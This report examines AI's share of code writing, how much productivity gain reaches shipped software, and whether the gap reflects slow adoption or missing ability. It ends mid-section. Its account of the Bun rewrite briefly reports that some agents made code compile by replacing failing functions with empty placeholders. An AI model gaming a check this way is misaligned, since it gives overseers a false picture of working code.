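No two rows in this table have the same numerator and denominator, so averaging them or drawing a trend line across them would be meaningless. Measuring a trend requires figures from the same source at different dates, such as GitHub's 17% and 40%.

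| Source and date | Method | Counted as AI | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues, December 2024 | Classifier | Functions that look AI-written | Python functions by US contributors to open-source projects | 30% |
| Robbes and colleagues, February 2026 | Search for traces | Projects with signs of an agent | 128,018 GitHub projects | 22–29% |
| AI World, May 2026 | Co-author marks | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | Pull requests in a million critical open-source repositories | 10% |
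| Amplifying, September 2026 | Agent marks | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Sample of pull requests on public GitHub | 32.5% |
| GitHub, September 2026 | Platform records | Pull requests with a first draft by a detected agent | Pull requests on GitHub, public and private | Over 40% |
| Sonar, October 2025 | Developers' estimates | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Code committed by developers who use AI | 42% |
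| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Developers' estimates | Code fully generated by agents | Each developer's work code in the previous month | 47% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Survey | Developers who use agents at least weekly | Professional developers | 90% |
| New Relic, in EconoTimes, June 2026 | Managers' estimates | Code that AI generated or significantly refactored | Weekly code output of larger US firms already using AI | 51–75% at two-thirds of firms |
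| Google, in Pichai, April 2026 | Company statement | AI-generated code that engineers approved | Google's new code | 75% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Records of Claude use | Tasks with enough Claude use, at half weight if Claude only assists | Working time in US computer and mathematical jobs | 33% |

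## From code to shipped software: studies of developers and firms

AI could write most of a bank's new code without customers noticing a change in its app. Economists have followed developers and firms from before they adopted AI tools until months afterwards to measure how much of the extra code becomes software that people use. One study, by Demirer and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools multiplied the lines of code these developers wrote but raised their number of releases by only about 30%.

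### From lines to releases

Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's internal Copilot data, or traces in public code such as an instruction file for Claude Code, to date when each developer adopted AI. They compared adopters with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it without leaving a trace. Developers also tend to try new tools when they are busy, which could make any tool seem to help, so the researchers chose comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the matching date.

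These are the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
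| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 741% figure covers only lines of code and only interactive agents. Lines are also the easiest of these measures to inflate, because agents tend to write wordier code than people.

The last column adds up the three effects, which were measured on different groups of people. The autocomplete figures describe developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures describe people who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents can't publish a release, so the researchers gave no estimate of these agents' effect on releases.

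The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If a hobbyist goes from one commit a week to two and a professional goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains from AI. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. For autonomous agents, the figures were 105% and 7%. Total work on GitHub therefore probably rose by much less than the percentages in the table.

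As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting change with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but rose 23% with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if that whole 23% arose because busy developers are more likely to adopt new tools, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

The release figures are the weakest in the table. They cover only the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting the tool. The gain was 29% for those who adopted Claude Code but close to zero for those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent.

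A count of releases can also miss improvements. If AI doubled the number of fixes in each of the invented bank's releases, the bank would still publish four releases a year. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used new software.

### More apps, no more users

The researchers looked at app stores for evidence of shipped software. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, reaching 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such increase.

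People didn't use the new apps any more than earlier ones. In all three stores with usage data, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't even serving small groups of users better, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. But the flat totals make it unlikely that AI has produced many popular new apps.

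The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were worse or people had no more time and attention for apps than before. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what the invented bank's engineers work on.

### How a bottleneck absorbs the gain

To explain why the effects shrink, the researchers built a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. Merged changes, for example, require both pull requests and people to review them. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by this factor:

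[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives, so a 1% increase in pull requests would raise merged changes by about θ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra pull requests can make up for a lack of review. If σ is close to zero, extra pull requests add almost nothing without more review. If σ is 1 or more, adding pull requests could raise output without limit, even with the same number of reviewers.

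Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Take an illustrative θ of 0.5 and suppose AI doubles the number of pull requests:

1. A is 2, so A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125.
2. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5, or 0.5625.
3. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21.

Doubling the number of pull requests therefore produces only 21% more merged changes. If merged changes then go through another stage with the same θ and σ, the gain shrinks to about 9%. Even an unlimited supply of pull requests would increase merged changes by only about 26%, because as A grows, A^(−3) approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5.

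The researchers estimate θ at 0.75, which gives a gain of 43% for a doubling and a maximum of 59%. They chose θ and σ to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. Starting from the 228% gain in lines, the formula predicts gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36%), 19% for pull requests (11%), 13% for projects (14%) and 9% for releases (10%). The fit is good, but less impressive because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match five results.

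Interactive agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, more than three times the maximum the formula gives if we assume that agents, too, only write lines. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that agents also help directly with later stages.

### If AI also does the review

The 26% limit depends on holding human effort fixed. In the formula, a developer who saves ten hours of coding spends none of them on review, and the firm neither hires more reviewers nor gives them better tools. The researchers call this a significant simplification. Developers could shift saved time to review, so the fitted values may partly reflect how little they had done so by early 2026.

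If AI makes each hour of review B times as productive, the factor becomes:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)B^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With θ at 0.5, doubling both pull requests and review productivity doubles the number of merged changes, instead of raising it by 21%. The limit also changes from 1.26 to 1.26 × B. If AI can review changes without human help, review no longer limits output, and the bottleneck moves to the next stage that still needs people. The model describes the effect of AI speeding up some stages and not others, but it can't predict which stages will still need people.

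In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggested that firms can already address the later stages by making teams smaller and moving people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. He expects AI to help with processes that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, which would include some of the red tape around approvals.

### What happened at 718 firms

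GitHub's public records miss most of what companies do. Chen and Stratton instead used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events, such as commits and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security reviews, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton assume that these delays had little to do with how fast the firms were growing, which lets them compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

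AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools.

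The researchers measured output by counting resolved issues (pieces of work that have gone live) and completed epics (whole features or projects). Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The data rule out a gain of more than 12%. If lines of code rose by 30%, output rose by at most about two-fifths as much. The true gain in output could be zero, or it could be 10%, which would be valuable to many firms.

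Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become larger, which would have meant that engineers did more work while resolving the same number. They predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average didn't change.

They did find a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The extra comments and revisions suggest that reviewers had more changes to review and more problems to deal with in each one.

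Chen and Stratton found no detectable fall in employment. They could rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but among its engineers they could rule out only a decline of more than 13.8%. A typical firm could therefore have cut one engineer in ten because of agents without the study detecting it.

Agents' share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled between the end of the data and September. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November, and that it now covers 655 firms with data up to August. He thinks the new version supports his view that developers produce code faster than they can read it.

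### A company that doubled its pull requests

Some firms have done much better than that average. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for as much AI use as the engineers wanted.

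The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

AI may not have caused all of this increase, because output also rose in early 2026 among developers who weren't using the tools. When He and colleagues compared each adopter with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The true effect could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09, depending on how much of the company-wide rise came from AI in other ways, such as automated review. Some stricter methods found much smaller increases, of around 15%, though these estimates probably understate a gain that grows with use.

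The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests for new features also roughly doubled, judging by their titles.

The company managed this by changing how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated AI review covered 84%, up from 19%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

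In the terms of Demirer and colleagues' model, the company let B rise along with A. But some of the increase in B may reflect lower review standards, since a reviewer who approves a change without reading it looks very productive in these data.

The best evidence against a drop in quality is that engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after merging them. Engineers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to change in three years.

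He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company was well placed to benefit. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This suggests a smaller gain for the invented bank, whose programs date from the 1990s.

Cost doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Even the April figure is small next to an engineer's salary.

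### The trial that found a slowdown

In a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The trial had only 16 participants, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. People still cite the result in arguments about AI coding, and Rogelberg (2026) reported on it in January 2026 in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*.

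METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task, so busy or enthusiastic developers couldn't distort the comparison. This gave the trial a great advantage over the other studies. But it tested tools from early 2025 on projects the developers already knew very well, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR believes the real gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

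These problems make randomised trials less useful as the tools improve. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and has also turned to surveys. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had wrongly thought AI was speeding them up.

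### Programmers' jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) looked for effects of AI on employment in occupations that involve a lot of programming, which make up about 3.7% of American jobs. Employment in these occupations grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT came out and by about 1% a year afterwards.

The slowdown happened partly because the industries that employ programmers grew more slowly. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would have been if each industry had kept them at a constant share of its workforce. Relative to that benchmark, growth was about three percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT's release than before, which comes to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

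This doesn't mean that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because the number of programmers was still growing and many people who might have become programmers presumably found other work. A change in the tax deduction for software development may also have reduced hiring in 2022. With broader or narrower definitions of which occupations count as programming, the estimates mostly pointed the same way but often lost statistical significance.

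The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which gives some support to AI as a cause. But the slowdown began before interactive agents, the tools with the largest measured effects on coding, spread from early 2025. Crane and Soto suggest that firms may have hired less because they expected AI to do more of the work soon. If so, employment can fall before AI can replace anyone, and a forecaster who dated automation from hiring figures would put it too early.

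Expectations could also explain why Chen and Stratton found no effect on jobs. They compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't. If both kinds of firm stopped hiring because their managers had read the same predictions, the comparison would show no difference.

### How long the gains take to reach users

The delay between using AI and benefiting from it has at least two parts. One part, the time until developers merge more code, seems to be short. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average adopter's gain levelled off after the first month. Adopters opened 1.32 times as many pull requests after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine.

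The company took ten months to double its output largely because it took that long for enough people to use AI heavily. The quarter of adopters who used it most roughly tripled their pull requests, while light users saw no increase. Some of the heavy users may have been unusually productive for other reasons, but the pattern suggests that firms gain little by just waiting after they buy a tool.

The other part is the time between merging code and delivering better software, and there is much less evidence about it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive agents affected commits almost at once, but their effect on releases built up gradually over 30 weeks. Chen and Stratton couldn't detect any gain in finished work. The study by He and colleagues measured output only as far as pull requests, so the company it covered may not have delivered twice as much to its customers.

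These studies are too short to show whether larger gains will come later or not at all. If firms are still reorganising, as the productivity J-curve predicts, those that adopted agents in early 2025 should deliver noticeably more software by 2027 than similar firms that adopted later. If review or customers' attention is a lasting bottleneck, the early adopters' gains will stay about as modest as they are now until that bottleneck is removed.

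The studies also disagree about why gains grow after adoption. Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits levelled off during the summer of 2025 and then jumped when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. Copilot's first users in 2022, who had the same model throughout, saw no such rise. These results suggest better models mattered more than practice.

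He and colleagues found instead that gains grew with how much a developer had already used AI, and that AI users' lead over non-users didn't grow after any of three model releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a reliable comparison. Developers who produce more also accumulate more AI use, so that use may partly result from their high output.

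The invented bank's timeline could shift by months depending on whether better models or practice causes most of the growth. If better models do, its engineers could start in 2029 with agents that are useful from the first week, and today's firms are seeing slow benefits partly because the AI isn't good enough yet. If practice does, the bank's engineers will have to build up the same experience as everyone before them, however good the agents are by then.

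## Is the gap slow adoption or missing ability?

AI agents can finish some programming tasks that would take a person a week, but people still do much of the coding at most companies, and firms that use agents have increased their output of code far more than their output of finished software. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), argue that people will still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, whatever the models can do. Dario Amodei thinks companies are adopting AI very fast, but that adoption still takes time. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei on his podcast, suspects that when firms don't use AI, the reason is usually that it isn't good enough yet.

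If Patel is right, one much better model could close most of the gap within months. If Amodei is right, the gap would keep shrinking for a while even if models stopped improving. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, neither time nor better models will close it completely.

### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software development to a sandwich with three layers. "Decide" means working out what customers need and specifying it, "execute" covers design and code, and "deliver" covers testing a change, integrating it into the system, maintaining it and taking responsibility if it fails. They think AI has already compressed the middle layer, which was often a small part of the job even before AI. A 2019 paper they cite found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study.

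They expect competition between companies to keep people making decisions. Once every bank can get good advice from a model on which features to add to its app, that advice gives no bank an advantage, and people move on to decisions the model can't make. Software also keeps getting more complex, so they don't expect such decisions to run out. Their argument about delivery is that even if AI became reliable enough to ship a payment system alone, society could use liability law, regulation and professional norms to keep people accountable for it. Engineers would then be like crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting.

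But responsibility doesn't determine how much checking people do. A bank's chief executive is responsible for millions of lines of code she has never read. How much her engineers check depends partly on how often the AI makes mistakes, which is a matter of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code they haven't fully tested and understood. They also cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI multiplied lines of code but raised releases by only 30%. This is good evidence of a bottleneck after coding, but the same figures would appear if agents weren't yet good enough at testing and review.

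The Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separated the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from the adoption and diffusion of those products. It argued that each has its own speed limits and forecast that large economic effects would take decades. Some of that time passes before the capability date, because companies can't use a new method until somebody builds a product with it.

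Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point to both slow organisational change and missing ability. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and want to find out which bottlenecks reform could remove. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

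### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei told Patel that he sees fast exponential growth both in what models can do and in how widely the economy uses them, with use lagging behind ability. He thinks AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology, but that there are still limits to its speed. Legal reviews and budgets hold up large companies, and he also described many small obstacles. For example, an agent may need a new security permission, or an old program that checks code before release may no longer work with the new process. The model can rewrite that program, but somebody has to notice the problem, ask for the change and wait for it.

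He also said that some large companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, and moved much faster than when Anthropic had tried to sell them plain access to its models. The lawyers and security staff were presumably much the same in both cases, so the adoption lag seems to depend on how useful the product is. A forecaster who adds a fixed two-year lag to every capability date would miss this.

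Amodei has an obvious interest in blaming slow customers rather than a weak product, but he didn't claim that the models were already good enough for everything. In the same interview, in February 2026, he guessed that coding models were speeding up work at Anthropic by 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic doesn't have to buy Claude, so slow purchasing can't explain why its gain was still so small.

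### Patel's objection

Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", meaning that slow adoption is an excuse for AI that can't do the job. He had made the argument at more length in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a new employee may not be useful for months. AI should be much easier to take on, because it can read a company's documents in minutes and a firm that has tested one copy of a model can run as many more as it likes. If AI could do an employee's work, firms would therefore adopt it faster than they hire people.

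As evidence, Patel compared the revenue of AI companies with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He put the revenue at four orders of magnitude less. Three would have been closer, since Anthropic alone was earning about $10 billion a year by then, but the gap was still enormous. He thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. His human editors come to understand his audience over many months. A model can do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but it has no comparable way to improve with his feedback.

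The comparison with hiring leaves out how much firms have already invested in being able to hire. A bank has employment contracts, background checks, managers, insurance and a procedure for dealing with an engineer who steals customer data, but it may have no procedure for an AI agent that leaks the same data. Firms built these arrangements over many decades, and even a very capable AI would arrive before most of the equivalents for AI existed.

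In his essay, Patel excluded coding from his claim that AI wasn't providing much value, but in the interview he asked why there was no "renaissance of software" if coding tools were so productive. He also suggested that AI had advanced quickly in coding because the code records much of what a new employee would have to learn. Amodei replied that a model can learn this by reading the code, and that he rarely heard complaints about agents being new to a project. For software, Patel's argument therefore applies best to knowledge that nobody wrote down, like the bank's reason for rounding interest differently on old accounts.

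### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about who will use AI and when:

| Comparison | Narayanan and Kapoor | Amodei | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different companies | People keep deciding and delivering everywhere, even at AI companies | Startups are months ahead of large companies | Companies with similar work use AI about equally |
| Same developers, new model | Much more code, little change in what people are responsible for | A quick jump wherever the tools already have approval | A large jump, including at big companies |
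| Same companies and model, a year later | Little change in who decides and delivers | Use keeps rising | Use levels off |

Suppose a startup lets agents fix every bug they can, and when a new model comes out, the share they fix rises from 40% to 70%. At a bank, the share rises only from 10% to 15%. The startup's 30-point rise comes from better AI, because it was already using the old model wherever it worked.

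The 55-point difference between the startup and the bank is harder to interpret, since the bank's bugs may be more difficult. To check, the bank tests the new model on a sample of its old bug reports in a safe copy of its system, and the model fixes 50% of them. So 20 of the 55 points reflect missing ability, because the bank's bugs are harder, and the other 35 reflect ability the bank isn't using.

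Even this trial can't show whether the 35-point gap is a delay or a permanent choice. If the bank keeps the same model for a year and its share rises towards 50%, Amodei's explanation fits. If the share stays at 15% because managers want an engineer to handle anything involving customers' money, Narayanan and Kapoor's fits better.

### The same model at different companies

Amodei says startups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do. His view predicts this kind of difference, since engineers at both can install the tool equally easily, but the evidence is his own claim about a product his company sells.

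Chen and Stratton's study gives more independent support, because internal approvals helped determine when each firm adopted the tools. Unlike large companies, open-source projects mostly have no purchasing department, and Robbes and colleagues found that large, mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. This suggests that large companies are slow to adopt agents more because of their procedures than because of the size of their programs. This evidence is modest, since a project counted as an adopter even if an agent had done hardly anything.

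AI can also do more for some companies than for others. At the software company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output much more in newer code repositories than in older ones. The engineers all had the same employer, target and access to AI, so the age of the code seems to matter independently of company procedures. If agents do more at a startup than at a bank, that is probably partly because the startup's code is newer.

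### The late-2025 models

The best natural experiment with a new model began in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at about the same time. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gathers developers' accounts of the change. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, described models as improving gradually until they cross "an invisible capability line" and can solve many harder problems. Adam Tornhill stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and now directs agents.

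The note also mentions that people who had been too busy to experiment with AI had time to try it over the Christmas break. If free time was the main cause of the jump in use, the jump would be weak evidence about AI's ability.

Demirer and colleagues' data help separate slow adoption from missing ability. The early Claude Code users whose gains jumped when Opus 4.5 came out had already been using the tool for months, so they hadn't just discovered it over the holidays. Comparing them with developers from exactly a year earlier should also remove ordinary seasonal changes. A better model is by far the most likely explanation, although improvements to Claude Code itself may have helped.

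A small improvement in ability can cause a large jump in use. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes. If the agent fails, the developer has lost those 40 minutes and still has to do the task by hand. The agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. If its success rate rose from 60% to 70%, a developer could therefore go from never using the agent for such tasks to always using it.

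Layoffs are a better measure of what executives expect from AI than of what it can do. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder Jack Dorsey cited the improvement in models in late 2025. If AI had replaced 4,000 people within three months, that would be strong evidence for Patel's view. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and that a data scientist who quit reported "very limited gains in productivity". They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use.

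### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The translation of Bun into a new programming language shows what agents can do when adoption is hardly an obstacle, because the project's owner had the newest model, plenty of money and no need for anybody's approval. Bun is a widely used program for running and building software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. He published his account in July (Bun, 2026).

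The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner thought rewriting it by hand would take three engineers who knew the program well about a year, with no time for other work, so Bun would never have attempted it. With Claude, the rewrite took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14, and used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

Bun describes a carefully organised process:

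1. Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide.
2. He tried the method on three of the program's 1,448 files.
3. About 64 copies of Claude then translated the rest. Two other copies looked for mistakes in each piece of work, and another fixed what they found.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors that prevented the new code from compiling, meaning that the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program.
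5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed.

Sumner watched the agents work. When something went wrong, he changed the process, including the agents' instructions, rather than correcting the code by hand. Early on, agents undid each other's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders.

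This is a strong case of a new model making a difference while the engineer and the program stayed the same. Sumner didn't expect the experiment to work and changed his mind within days. Bun's procedures hadn't stopped him from doing it earlier, so for this kind of task, the obstacle had been the AI's ability.

Getting the new version to users took much longer. Bun released it as a stable version on August 20 (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), 14 weeks after Sumner merged the code. If a rewrite by hand had taken a year and the release another 14 weeks, AI would have made the translation 33 times as fast but the whole project only about four times as fast. The fourfold figure slightly understates the speedup from AI, because the release also contained new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues.

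Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* documents that Sumner missed his announced release date of July 7 and several later ones. Meanwhile, Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted the open pull requests from Bun's bot that were waiting for a decision, and found 1,277 on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. That looks very much like Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, although some of the requests may have been duplicates or not worth merging.

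Anthropic was relying on its model's Rust version of Bun nine weeks before most other users had a stable release. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had used the Rust version since June 17, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found 563 Rust file names in the copy on his own computer. Part of the reason may be that the Rust version had to work only for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, while a public release has to work for everyone.

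### Why Bun was an easy case

A translation has an unusually complete specification because the old program shows what the new one should do. Nobody had to ask customers what they wanted or decide which features to build. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks. Sumner's team had written it in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so the same tests could check both versions, and the agents could find most of their mistakes without asking a person.

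The tests didn't catch every bug. Bun reported 19 new ones and had fixed them all by July. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, strongly criticized the code Bun's team had written before the rewrite. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* that he also asked why, if the tests were so good, they hadn't caught the old version's bugs. The question is fair, and passing the tests doesn't prove that the new code is safe. But Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that tests can miss, except in blocks that programmers mark as "unsafe", which held about 4% of the new code.

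Software engineers who want to copy Bun's Rust rewrite with AI need similar conditions. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He considers the last the weakest requirement, because language models are known to be good at routine work like code migrations. He adds that a simpler project or cheaper models could reduce the cost.

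Company demonstrations can be even harder to generalise from. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Simple operating systems are common student projects with many examples online, and Google hadn't released the code or logs that would show whether the agents had copied one. The five still counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

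The invented bank's programs from the 1990s have few tests, and the people who understood them have retired. An agent could translate every line into a modern language, but the bank would have no good way to tell whether the result was correct. The small gain He and colleagues found in older repositories is the best available measurement of this problem. The bank could easily do worse, because that measurement comes from a software company that was well placed to benefit from AI, and "older" there means only that the code dates from before 2022.

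A missing test suite can count as slow adoption or as missing ability. The bank could pay engineers to write the tests, which would be a complementary investment, or wait for a model that can work out the correct behaviour from old code and a few conversations with staff. A forecaster has to say which kind of work the capability date covers. The date for translating a well-tested program with an expert in charge was no later than Fable 5's public release, but Bun's success doesn't establish a date for old programs without tests.

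### How much each view explains

Amodei's account explains much of the difference between companies in how much code AI writes at any one time, because firms with access to the same tools adopt them at different dates. Patel's account better explains how that amount grows over time. Experienced Claude Code users did more with the tool when a better model arrived, and Sumner could attempt a project he had ruled out. The two effects also reinforce each other, since a more useful model gives a company a reason to hurry its legal review. Any estimate like "60% adoption, 40% ability" would therefore change with every new model, and no study has measured such a split.

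The evidence is much less clear on why extra code produces so little extra software. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that writing code faster doesn't remove the work of choosing features or taking responsibility for them, and Bun's long wait for a release fits their account. But people may be checking agents' work because the law will always require it and customers will always expect it, or because agents still make too many mistakes. Both reasons apply at most companies in 2026, so we can't tell from the data how much checking would remain if mistakes became rare.

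Comparing industries with different rules could help separate slow adoption from missing ability. A company that makes mobile games can ship a mistake and fix it the next day, and no regulator requires a person to approve each change. If agents become as reliable as good engineers and game companies still review most changes by hand, habit or preference must be holding them back. If game companies stop reviewing while banks continue, accountability probably explains the difference. If both stop within a few months of the same model's release, Patel's explanation will have been right for most of the gap.

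## How earlier forecasts about AI coding fared

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast about AI coding at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on March 10, 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The first period ended on September 10, 2025, and the second on March 10, 2026.

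He added that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. Some news coverage was less careful. Three days later, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) described industry leaders as warning that AI "will be doing all new coding and programming" within months.

### What Amodei left open

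Amodei's wording leaves out most of what a scorer needs to know:

- Whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but "the code" could also mean all code everywhere.
- Whether he was counting lines of code or whole tasks.
- Which code counts. Engineers now have AI write small scripts that they run once and delete, and these never become part of a product.
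- How much a person may change. If an engineer rewrites 30 of the AI's 100 lines, the AI's share could be 100% or 70%.
- How sure he was. He gave no probabilities, and a forecast that something "may" happen is compatible with any result.

### Anthropic's own code

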